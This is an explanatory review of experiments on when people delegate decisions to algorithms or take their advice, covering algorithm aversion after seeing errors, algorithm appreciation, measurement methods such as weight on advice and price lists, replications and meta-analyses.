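# What experiments show about when people hand decisions to algorithms

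## What counts as handing a decision to an algorithm, and how is it measured?

Software now makes or proposes many decisions that people used to make alone, such as what to charge for a hotel room or which applicants to admit. Psychologists and economists run experiments to find out when people let an algorithm decide and when they decide for themselves. In this research, "algorithm" covers very different things. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the word in *Algorithm Aversion* for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, such as a statistical model that predicted how well business students would do. Later experiments use neural networks, pricing programs that learn by trial and error, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. OpenAI's Dots assistants can now send emails and make purchases for their users, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight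 with Meta Muse*. How people treated a formula in 2015 is weak evidence about how they treat an assistant that can act for them, so every result should be reported with its date and the type of algorithm.

People's refusal to use algorithms became a puzzle after studies found that statistical formulas often predicted better than experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and concluded that formulas outperformed people. In 2000 Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. According to Dietvorst and colleagues' summary of that work, algorithms did about 10% better on average and beat human judges far more often than the reverse. Yet experts and laypeople continued to prefer human forecasts. Algorithm aversion means choosing one's own or another person's judgement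 over an algorithm known to do at least as well.

### Delegation, advice and the right to override

Delegation means letting an algorithm or another person make the final decision. In advice-taking, a person sees a recommendation but still makes the decision themselves. Reliance is any observed use of an algorithm, whether by delegating or by taking advice. It differs from stated trust, which is the confidence people report on a questionnaire. People who report trust may or may not delegate.

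When a person can override an algorithm, it is less clear whether they have handed over the decision, because the algorithm's choice takes effect only if they let it stand. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested how much the right to override matters in a paid laboratory experiment in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Their 300 participants played firms in two-seller markets, where the cheaper seller wins all the customers. In two of the three treatments, participants could adopt a pricing algorithm at the start of each of five games. The algorithm had learned in simulations to hold the price at the level that earns both firms the most, and to punish a rival who undercut it. Under "Outsourcing", adopting the algorithm committed the participant to its prices for the whole game. Under "Recommendation", the algorithm's price was filled in by default,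 but the participant could change it.

Adoption averaged 53% under Outsourcing and 29 percentage points more under Recommendation. On the definitions above, only the Outsourcing figure is a delegation rate; the higher figure is the share of people willing to receive advice. Adopting a recommendation cost nothing and did not commit participants to using it, and it gave them a hint of what a rival with the same algorithm would charge. Participants repeatedly overrode the suggested prices.

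People's power to override an algorithm also varies in degree. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts, in some cases only slightly. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) varied the role of a single language model while 243 online participants bargained in groups of three. In different games, the model volunteered recommendations as an Advisor, gave feedback as a Coach or played on the person's behalf as a Delegate. People liked the Advisor best, although groups did best with the Delegate. Because only the model's role changed, this preference was about how authority was divided between the person and the model.

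### Compared with whom?

These experiments also all compare the algorithm with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can change the result. In most of their 2015 studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose between a model's forecasts and their own. In one study, the alternative was another, anonymous participant's forecasts. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This effect, called algorithm appreciation, weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

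When people choose between an algorithm and themselves, their choice reflects their opinion of algorithms, their opinion of their own skill, and any wish to stay in charge. Suppose 40% of participants delegate to an algorithm that outperforms them, but only 25% would delegate to an equally skilled human. The first figure alone would look like aversion to algorithms, but the second shows that most of the reluctance has nothing to do with machines. An experiment therefore needs both comparisons. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) measured willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent, with deciding for oneself as the alternative in each case, and found that participants were more willing to delegate to the AI.

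### Four measures

The simplest measure is whether people make a decision themselves or let a delegate make it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) used this measure for a choice between two charities, one supplying a mosquito net for one child and the other vitamin A for seven. Before choosing, participants could pass the decision to a delegate. For some, the delegate was an AI (a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves), and for others it was another participant. The resulting delegation rate is easy to understand but rather coarse, because it counts someone who would have paid ten dollars to keep the decision the same as someone who barely cared.

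Dietvorst and colleagues had people stake a bonus on one of two forecasters. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers who had to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. They would earn $1 for each of ten forecasts that fell within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether to use their own estimates or the model's "to determine your bonuses for all 10 rounds", and they could not switch afterwards. Participants who picked the model still had to make all ten forecasts themselves, so nobody could choose it merely to save work. This is a good measure of which forecaster people would rather have their pay depend on, but it also yields only one choice per person.

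Researchers can measure the strength of a preference in money. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) proposed a menu that varies how much a person receives for ceding control. In an invented example, each row offers a choice between "I decide" and "the algorithm decides and my pay changes by x", where x runs from minus $3 to plus $3 in steps of a dollar. The participant fills in every row, and the experimenter carries out her choice from one row drawn at random. She expects to earn $6 alone and $8 through the algorithm, so if only money matters to her, she should cede control in every row where x is above minus $2. If she refuses at x = 0 and accepts at plus $1, she is turning down a $2 gain but not a $3 one, so keeping the decision is worth between $2 and $3 to her. If she refuses because she wants to decide for herself, that amount is a control premium,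 the expected payoff a person gives up in order to decide. A dislike of algorithms would produce the same number, so the human comparison matters here too.

The random draw gives people a reason to answer truthfully. It works like the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, in which a person bids for an item, a price is drawn at random, and the person buys at that price if the bid is at least as high. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes a version with prices between $0 and $15 for premium access to a language model. If access is worth $6 to someone, bidding $9 when the price turns out to be $8 makes her overpay by $2, while bidding $4 when the price is $5 makes her miss a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. Bidding $6 avoids both mistakes, because her bid determines whether she buys but doesn't affect the price. This incentive depends on the trade taking place. In the *Artificial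 Aesthetics* experiment, the payments did not depend on the bids, so a careless bid cost participants nothing.

Advice-taking needs a different measure, since the final answer may lie anywhere between the person's first thought and the recommendation. In what psychologists call a judge-advisor experiment, the participant gives an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

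weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice 140 and the final estimate 120, the participant has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it in full. Even a weight of 1 is not delegation, because she could have rejected the advice after seeing it.

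The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) adds that it is unstable when the two are close and can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, with a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 105, the weight is 5. Such experiments typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which also warns that a mean may hide a mixture of strategies. The mean is 0.3 if ten people each move 30% of the way to the advice, but also if seven ignore it and three copy it.

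*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives 0.5 as a general benchmark for how much weight to put on well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate, because two equally good estimates should count equally. *Strategic Advice* gives a more general formula, in which the weight should be r / (1 + r), where r is the precision of the advice relative to one's own estimate (precision is high when errors are small). The weight should therefore be 0.5 when the two are equally precise and 0.75 when the advice is three times as precise. By the same formula, the typical weight of 0.3 would suit advice with a little over 40% of the precision of one's own estimate, which would be low for a good forecasting model. A raw weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the adviser is or seems to be. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 independent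 samples, analyses advisers separately according to whether participants perceived their quality as high, neutral or low.

### When is refusal a mistake?

For the choice to delegate, the benchmark is a comparison of expected payoffs. A person who cares only about payoff should delegate when

expected payoff from the algorithm − any fee > expected payoff from deciding oneself

If the model in the admissions bet had, say, a 20% chance of hitting each target and a participant had a 15% chance, she would earn an average of $2 over ten forecasts by backing the model and $1.50 by backing herself. Backing herself would therefore cost her 50 cents on average. When the choice is between the model and another person, that person's expected payoff replaces her own in the comparison.

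A preference for the human can be called an error only if the chooser knows that the algorithm does at least as well. Some participants in the 2015 experiments had seen no forecasts from either the human or the model. They knew little more than that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model on data from hundreds of past students. A participant who chose her own forecasts on that information may have misjudged which would do better without being prejudiced against algorithms. Experimenters can reduce this uncertainty by showing participants a track record. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran their price list both with and without information about the algorithm's performance. Normann and colleagues let participants practise against their pricing algorithm and showed them what firms had earned in an earlier experiment when neither, one or both of them used it. But in a market, even a full record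 cannot establish whether delegating will earn more, because the return depends on what the rival does. The opening price set by Normann and colleagues' algorithm earned 120 points a round if the other firm matched it and nothing if the other firm undercut it.

Calling it an error not to delegate also assumes that the person cares only about payoff. Irlenbusch (2026) points out in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of the experimental economics, that resistance may express principled concerns about agency or dignity. People may also have different tastes from the algorithm's objective. For example, an investment program may earn more on average by taking risks that its user would never accept. Declining to delegate is reasonable when there is this kind of misalignment, a gap between what the algorithm chooses and what the person would want chosen. In the charity experiment, the participants' own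 pay did not depend on the decision and neither charity was the correct answer, so the payoff benchmark does not apply.

By this benchmark, delegating too much is as much an error as delegating too little. Irlenbusch calls it over-reliance when people follow or delegate to a system despite evidence that it is unreliable. Whether an 80% delegation rate is good or bad therefore depends on how well the algorithm performs.

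### What real consequences add

Much of the evidence on what people think about algorithms comes from vignettes, which are short descriptions of imagined situations. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries, and a strong majority preferred human decision-makers. Such surveys can reach far more people than laboratory experiments and cover decisions that would be unethical to stage. But they measure opinions about who should decide, and respondents lose nothing by giving the answer that sounds right.

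An incentivised choice changes what the participant, or someone else, is really paid. Hüholt and Szech tested whether that matters with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States. One group made a charity decision with real consequences, as the experimenters paid out the donation for one participant in ten. The other group made the same decision hypothetically. Delegation to the AI was 25.9% in the hypothetical version and 29.7% in the real one, while delegation to a human fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. The AI's lead over the human was therefore about 5 points in the hypothetical version and about 14 in the real one, so the hypothetical choices gave the right direction but a large underestimate of the size.

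The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of a real donation, because the hypothetical version also removed the work of choosing. Participants in that version knew they would never have to pick a charity, even if they declined to delegate. But saving effort cannot be the whole explanation, because it would also have raised delegation to humans in the real version, and that fell.

A choice is incentivised when a participant's pay depends on it, so payment just for taking part doesn't count. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 that described their payments, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus. Most of the others paid a flat sum, so participants earned the same whether they ignored good advice or used it well.

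Bonuses in this field also tend to be small. Dietvorst and colleagues paid at most $10 for accuracy in the laboratory and $1 online, and participants in the pricing experiment earned €18.61 on average, including €6 for turning up. Carelessness therefore costs participants some money, but the stakes are far lower than in decisions about a pension or a medical diagnosis.

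## Do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes?

People are often willing to bet on a forecasting model when they know little about it except that competent analysts built it. In the paper that named algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that far fewer were willing to after watching the model make forecasts. The experiments were all run before July 2014, and all of them used a statistical formula fitted to past data.

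### Five experiments with an imperfect model

Study 1 used the admissions task described above, in which participants chose whether their bonus for ten forecasts would depend on their own estimates or the model's. Before they chose, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of four conditions. In the "human" condition, participants made 15 unpaid practice forecasts and learned after each one how the student actually ranked. In the "model" condition, they made no forecasts but saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results. Participants in the "model-and-human" condition saw both their own errors and the model's, and those in the control condition saw neither.

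Study 2 put 206 people in the model-and-human condition and varied how they were paid. Studies 3a and 3b gave 410 and 1,036 online workers a different task, predicting where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, in departing airline passengers. They made as many as ten practice forecasts and then one paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. In Study 4, 354 people in the laboratory chose between the model's forecasts and those of a Study 1 participant.

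The model outperformed people in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. In Study 1, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing themselves. In Study 3b, the averages were 49 and 30 cents.

The teaching guide *An example data analysis* recomputed the choices in Study 1 from the original data, and a second guide, *Reproducing the original findings*, did the same for Study 3b. Both matched the published results. The table shows those choices alongside participants' average confidence in the model and in themselves, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

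| Errors seen before choosing | Study 1: backed the model | Study 1: confidence in model / self | Study 3b: backed the model | Study 3b: confidence in model / self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 3.04 / 2.70 | 54% | 3.75 / 2.92 |
| Own only | 63% | 3.17 / 2.47 | 60% | 3.61 / 2.78 |
| Model's only | 26% | 2.49 / 2.60 | 44% | 3.34 / 2.83 |
| Both | 23% | 2.63 / 2.66 | 42% | 3.36 / 2.90 |

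Seeing the model perform cut support for it by about 40 percentage points in Study 1 and about 14 in Study 3b. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the effect. *Replication report resources*, a guide for students repeating the experiment, reports a similar-sized effect in Study 3a. Dietvorst and colleagues also disclosed that they ran Study 3b because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results.

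Study 4 also produced a significant drop, so the effect does not depend on people defending their own forecasts. Overall, though, participants were more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model make smaller errors on average than the human. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference for this subgroup was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

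Dietvorst and colleagues explained the result by saying that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route shrugs it off, but may stop using a GPS that makes the same error. In line with this, people's confidence in the model fell significantly after they saw it perform, in all four studies that tested this. Their confidence in the human fell significantly only in Study 4, even though the human made larger errors.

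But the confidence ratings don't fully explain the choices. After seeing the model err, participants were about as confident in it as in the human, yet most still chose the human. Most people who rated the two exactly equal also chose the human. Participants seem to have lost their extra confidence in the model and then defaulted to human judgement. The ratings may also be unreliable because participants gave them after choosing, and some may have adjusted them to fit their choices.

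### A taste for near-perfect answers

People might also prefer a human forecaster because they care about something other than average error. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. An increase in error from 0 to 2 would then feel worse than an increase from 10 to 12.

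Let v(e) stand for how bad an error of size e feels. Diminishing sensitivity means that v rises with e but ever more slowly, as the square root does. Now take an invented algorithm that is always off by 4, and a person who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half:

- algorithm: average error = 4; average badness = √4 = 2
- person: average error = (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5; average badness = (√0 + √9) / 2 = 1.5

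Someone with these feelings prefers the person, even though the person's average error is larger, but would prefer the algorithm if every unit of error felt equally bad.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti. In one, participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy, while the researchers varied how unpredictable the outcome was. Greater uncertainty made a perfect forecast less likely for any forecaster, including the algorithm, but it made participants more likely to choose their own predictions. This happened even among people who recognised the algorithm was better on average, because they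 believed their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

Later work by Dietvorst is consistent with this. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants believed the algorithm would beat them but stuck with their own forecasts when told it usually missed their performance goal. They compared the algorithm with that goal when they should have compared it with themselves. Dietvorst (2025) reports 16 more studies in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions* and concludes that laypeople often care more about being right than about how far off they are when wrong.

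Whether this preference is a mistake depends on how errors are penalized. Under the airline task's pay rule, a forecast that was off by more than six ranks earned nothing, so errors of 9 and 20 were treated the same. The invented algorithm above would earn 40 cents every time, while the person would average 50 cents, so preferring the riskier forecaster would be sensible. That reasoning would not apply to a retailer that has to pay for every unsold item.

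The real participants in the airline task were not that kind of forecaster, because they earned less than the model under the same rule. They didn't think they were either, since in every condition of Study 3b, participants on average rated the model as more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Among those who individually held that belief, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. A preference for near-perfect answers can therefore explain why people reject algorithms when outcomes are very uncertain, but it does not fully explain why fewer people choose an algorithm after seeing it err.

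### Does the effect replicate?

According to *Replication report resources*, the 2015 paper has had only one published replication, from 2021. Two researchers repeated Study 3b on the same online platform with the same algorithm and pay rule. Among participants who had seen no forecasts, 67% chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen both its errors and their own. This 20-point gap was larger than the gap of about 13 points between the matching conditions in the original study.

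The replication also included variations on the task. When participants had only 12 seconds for a forecast, 56% of those who had seen the errors chose the algorithm. The time limit lowered their confidence in themselves but did not change their confidence in the algorithm. Paying participants $2 regardless of accuracy did not significantly change their choice, nor did letting them pick which data the algorithm used. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2016 that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts does increase its use.

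Experiments with other designs have had less consistent results. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller studied how people treated an otherwise good adviser after it had given bad advice, and their results did not confirm algorithm aversion. But they had only 87 participants. *Replication report resources* suggests about 250 people in each of the two groups compared to detect a difference as large as the one in Study 3b, so their null result is weak evidence against an effect of that size. Earlier, in 1999, Dijkstra found that people still preferred an expert system (a program that applies rules written by specialists) after seeing it make mistakes, as Logg and colleagues note.

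Some apparent failures to replicate tested whether people dislike algorithms in general, not whether they abandon one after seeing it err. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not reproduce the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, ran a preregistered online experiment in which people judged answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. Both results count against a general dislike of algorithms, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not find one either. Most of their participants chose the model when they had not seen it err.

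The usual experimental design may exaggerate the aversion. *Not So Averse After All* criticises it for making people give up their own forecast entirely to use the algorithm's, which few forecasters would have to do at work. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains that studies in this literature have small samples and are rarely preregistered, and says that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read have openly available data. The 2015 experiments are a partial exception, because their data are public and other people have checked them.

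### What longer experience does

A single choice after ten or fifteen practice rounds cannot show whether people would return to the algorithm later. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with repeated choices. In November 2020, 143 students at a German university predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, earning 50 cents for every correct answer. In any round they could delegate the forecast to an algorithm, a formula that made the best use of four published factors but could not predict random shocks. The researchers told them in advance that the algorithm was right 70% of the time.

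Students who guessed would be right about half the time and earn an average of 10 cents less per round than if they delegated. They could also have done the algorithm's calculation by hand, but only five consistently did. Even so, just 28% delegated in the first round. Delegation averaged 25% over the first five rounds, 42% over the next five and 51% over the last five. Almost all of the increase came in the first half of the experiment.

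These students saw the algorithm fail repeatedly and used it more. Several differences may explain why experience had the opposite effect in 2014. Filiz and colleagues' participants knew the error rate beforehand, so they expected some wrong forecasts. After each round they also saw how much they would have earned by always delegating, which made any earnings lost by deciding for themselves obvious. And a rise-or-fall forecast is either right or wrong, so a preference for near-perfect answers could not affect their choices. Some of the increase may have come from tiredness, since delegating saved effort and there was no comparison group without feedback to rule this out.

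Use of the algorithm also started at very different levels in the two kinds of experiment. Experience lowered it to 42% in Study 3b and 47% in its replication, but raised it to 51% in the share-price task. The tasks differ too much to conclude anything from how close these figures are, but in all of them a large share of people kept relying on themselves even though this predictably left them worse off.

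An average of 51% could mean that everybody delegates about half the time or that half the people always delegate and the rest never do. A longitudinal study of 875 store managers found evidence of a split. It tracked their decisions about delegating tasks to AI and analysed them with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that uses a series of observed choices to infer an unobserved state (here, willingness to delegate) and estimate how it changes. Managers who recognised what the AI could do were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. Managers' appraisals of the AI's performance affected their willingness to delegate, and that willingness also affected how capable they judged the AI to be.

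Such a split could arise without any prejudice against machines. Suppose an algorithm is right 70% of the time and people give up on it if it fails on both of their first two tries. Then 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3) will give up because of bad luck alone. If they learn about the algorithm only by using it, they will never see the later successes that would have changed their minds. The students in the share-price experiment could not get stuck this way, because they saw the algorithm's result even in rounds when they made their own forecast.

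Managers who were more willing to delegate to the AI also tended to perform better. But they chose whether to delegate, so better managers may have been quicker to see the AI's value.

### Unequal forgiveness, high expectations or ordinary learning?

People who expect more from an algorithm than from a person will be more disappointed when the algorithm makes the same error, even if they treat humans and machines alike. In Study 3b, participants in the control condition expected the model to rank 61% of the states perfectly and themselves to rank 33% perfectly. The true figures were 12% and 4%.

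Suppose someone with these expectations watches both forecasters and settles halfway between what she expected and what happened. Her estimate for the model falls from 61% to about 36%, and her estimate for herself falls from 33% to about 18%. The estimate for the model drops by about 25 points and the one for herself by about 15, even though she applied the same rule to both. Participants who had seen both forecasters gave average estimates of 32% and 17%, close to hers. On this measure, high expectations and ordinary learning can explain why estimates for the model fell further, even if people forgive its mistakes as readily as their own.

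Another measure in the same study is harder to explain this way. The model was off by about 4.4 ranks on average. Control participants guessed 5.1, while those who had watched both forecasters guessed 6.5, so seeing the evidence made their estimates less accurate. Their estimates of their own average error stayed close to the true value of 8.3. This looks like a bias against the model, but it did not appear in Study 3a, where people who had seen both forecasters estimated the model's error as somewhat lower than the control group did.

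Part of the problem in Study 1 was that some participants had seen how well the model did without learning how well they would do themselves. They estimated that the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 28% of the time and that they would do so 33% of the time, so it made sense for them to choose their own forecasts. The actual rates were about 18% for the model and 14% for people.

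In Study 3b, participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own still believed, on average, that the model made smaller errors and got nearly twice as many states exactly right. Even so, 58% of them chose to rely on their own forecasts. Learning can account for much of the change in what people believed about the model, but someone who held those average beliefs and wanted only the larger bonus would still have chosen it. Something else must have influenced the choice, such as a habit of defaulting to one's own judgement or a wish to stay in charge.

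Seeing a fallible model at work makes people less likely to bet on it, at least when nobody has told them what error rate to expect. The evidence is weaker that people forgive algorithms less than humans for the same mistakes, because the experiments never isolated that effect. To do so, researchers would have to show people identical errors from a human and an algorithm that they had expected to perform equally well. In the 2014 experiments, both the errors and the expectations differed.

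People may also have a reason to treat a formula's mistakes as more informative than a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a person's past errors would be a poorer guide to the future than a formula's. But participants got no feedback during the paid rounds, so their expectation of improvement was misplaced in that experiment. In Study 1, those who had practised alongside the model were off by an average of 26.7 percentiles in practice, and participants as a whole were off by 26.6 in the paid rounds.

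Many current systems improve, which could change how people react to their errors. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* cites evidence that aversion depends on whether people think an algorithm learns from its mistakes. In one incentivised online experiment, people relied differently on human and algorithmic advisers after becoming familiar with them and seeing them err, but showing that an adviser could learn counteracted the effect of familiarity. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people may think a machine-learning system is more likely to make near-perfect forecasts than a fixed formula with the same record, though he had not tested this.

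## When do people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's?

People who have never watched an algorithm make a mistake often give its judgement more weight than another person's. Logg and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments finished by April 2018, showing everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. In most of them, the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe the same number as either an algorithm's output or other people's estimate.

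In the first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. People whose final guesses were accurate were entered in a $10 raffle. In the next, people forecast where ten songs would rank on the Billboard Hot 100 chart, again with a raffle for correct answers. In another, they read a description of Julia or Mike and predicted how that person would rate a potential date. Logg and colleagues mention no accuracy bonus for that task.

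| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting song ranks | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The team asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for researchers on judgement and decision-making, to predict the results of the attraction task. On average, they predicted that participants would give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it less.

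Even so, participants moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's advice in all three tasks. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received the guess of one randomly chosen person, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. If a participant's own guess is typically as good as anyone else's, the formula r / (1 + r) gives an ideal weight of 0.5 for the single person's guess and 314/315, or almost 1, for the algorithm's estimate. Participants actually gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell much further short of the ideal weight for the algorithm.

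### When the rival is oneself, or the judge is an expert

People also preferred the algorithm when they chose directly between advisers. When 52 participants could pick whose estimate of the man's weight to see, 39 picked the algorithm's. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues tested this with the airline task and statistical model from Dietvorst and colleagues. Their 403 participants could earn up to $1, depending on the accuracy of the forecast they chose. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when it was their own.

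Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both conditions, so a lower opinion of it does not explain the 22-point gap. They were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Logg and colleagues attribute the gap to this overconfidence, though a wish to decide for oneself would have had the same effect on the choice.

These results are compatible with the finding that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Nobody in Logg and colleagues' version saw a track record, so their 66% should be compared with the 54% in Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3b who chose the model without having seen any forecasts. High expectations make an algorithm's errors more disappointing and could also explain why people give its advice extra weight at first. The evidence for algorithm appreciation is therefore strongest where people get no feedback, as when they first use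 an algorithm or when its forecast will take years to check.

In 2016, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 professional forecasters who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed a man's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. More accurate forecasts earned more entries in a raffle. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they seem to have resisted advice in general.

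The professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the online workers' when the advice came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice hurt the professionals' accuracy, but three events are too few to support that conclusion well. One of the events, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, happened after the advice gave it a 12% chance, so following the advice closely would have led to a poor forecast.

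### Does the kind of task matter?

Whether people prefer an algorithm's judgement might depend on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, distinguished objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. They tested more than 1,400 people in four lab studies run online and more than 56,000 in two field studies. People trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. The researchers' explanation is that people think machines are capable of logic but not emotion, and so expect machines to do badly at tasks that humans approach by feel.

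Framing can change how objective a task seems. In one of the field studies, which Boston University summarises, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for dating advice from an algorithm when the advertisement said that quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. The study measured real behaviour, but clicking on an advertisement is a much smaller commitment than letting an algorithm choose a partner.

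Logg and colleagues found no such pattern. Labelling advice as an algorithm's made participants rely on it more, and the increase was about as large for songs and romance as for estimates of a man's weight. According to Boston University, Castelo and colleagues suggested that Logg and colleagues had studied decisions made for other people, which feel more distant than decisions for oneself. That could apply to the matchmaking task, but it doesn't fit the other two, in which participants made their own estimates and could win a prize for accuracy.

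The two teams may also have tested different kinds of subjectivity. Taste determines which songs become popular, but a song's chart position is a fact anyone can look up. People might doubt that an algorithm can find a song they will love and still accept that it can predict what millions of others will play.

### The description can reverse the preference

The two sets of experiments also differed in the human they compared with the algorithm. In one study by Castelo and colleagues, this was "a very well qualified person", whereas the human advisers in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments were ordinary participants. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) noticed that, across the literature, studies that found aversion tended to describe the human as a physician or other expert, while those that found appreciation tended to describe another participant.

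Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated numbers, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. They then saw a suggestion and could revise their estimate. Whatever its supposed source, the suggestion was always the participant's own first estimate plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9. Participants received a flat $4.50 or $3, so following bad advice did not reduce their pay.

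In the first experiment, the human was another online worker and the algorithm was an "Artificial Intelligence System". Both had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. Participants gave the AI's suggestions a weight of 0.57 and the human's 0.45. In the second experiment, the human suggestions came from a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the algorithm combined several online workers' answers. This time participants gave more weight to the experts, at 0.58, than to the algorithm, at 0.45.

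The third experiment compared six descriptions:

| Source of the suggestion | Weight on advice |
|---|---|
| Group of experts | 0.69 |
| AI system that outscored most participants | 0.61 |
| Randomly picked computer | 0.56 |
| Algorithm that combined workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Randomly picked person | 0.44 |
| Online worker who outscored most participants | 0.41 |

Comparing only the AI system with the online worker would have shown appreciation, while comparing only the combining algorithm with the experts would have shown aversion. The results also varied more with the description of the human (a range of 0.28) than with the description of the algorithm (0.10). Much of the disagreement about how people treat algorithms may therefore come from which humans the researchers chose for the comparison.

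The reversal between the first two experiments is good evidence that descriptions matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Hou and Jung discarded well over half of their participants for failing attention checks or giving unusable answers, which left 47, 36 and 129 people in the three experiments. In the third, after correcting for multiple comparisons, they found clear differences only between the experts and the other two humans. They also found that participants' ratings of each source's expertise statistically accounted for the effect of the label in the first two experiments. But participants gave those ratings after deciding how much of the advice to take, so some may have been justifying their decisions.

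### What the average experiment finds

Two teams have pooled this literature in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies statistically. Both express results as Cohen's d:

d = (average response to the AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation of responses

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, where a negative value means that people responded more favourably to the human. The studies appeared between 2002 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about AI agents that act for their users.

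An effect of d = −0.21 is small. If responses to both sources follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. For yes-or-no choices, a standard conversion from d to odds implies that if half of people followed a human's recommendation, about 41% would follow an AI's. Given the spread of answers in Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing task, an effect of this size would be a difference of about 0.08 in their measure of the weight people gave to advice. They found algorithm appreciation of d = 0.42 in that task, which is twice as large and in the opposite direction.

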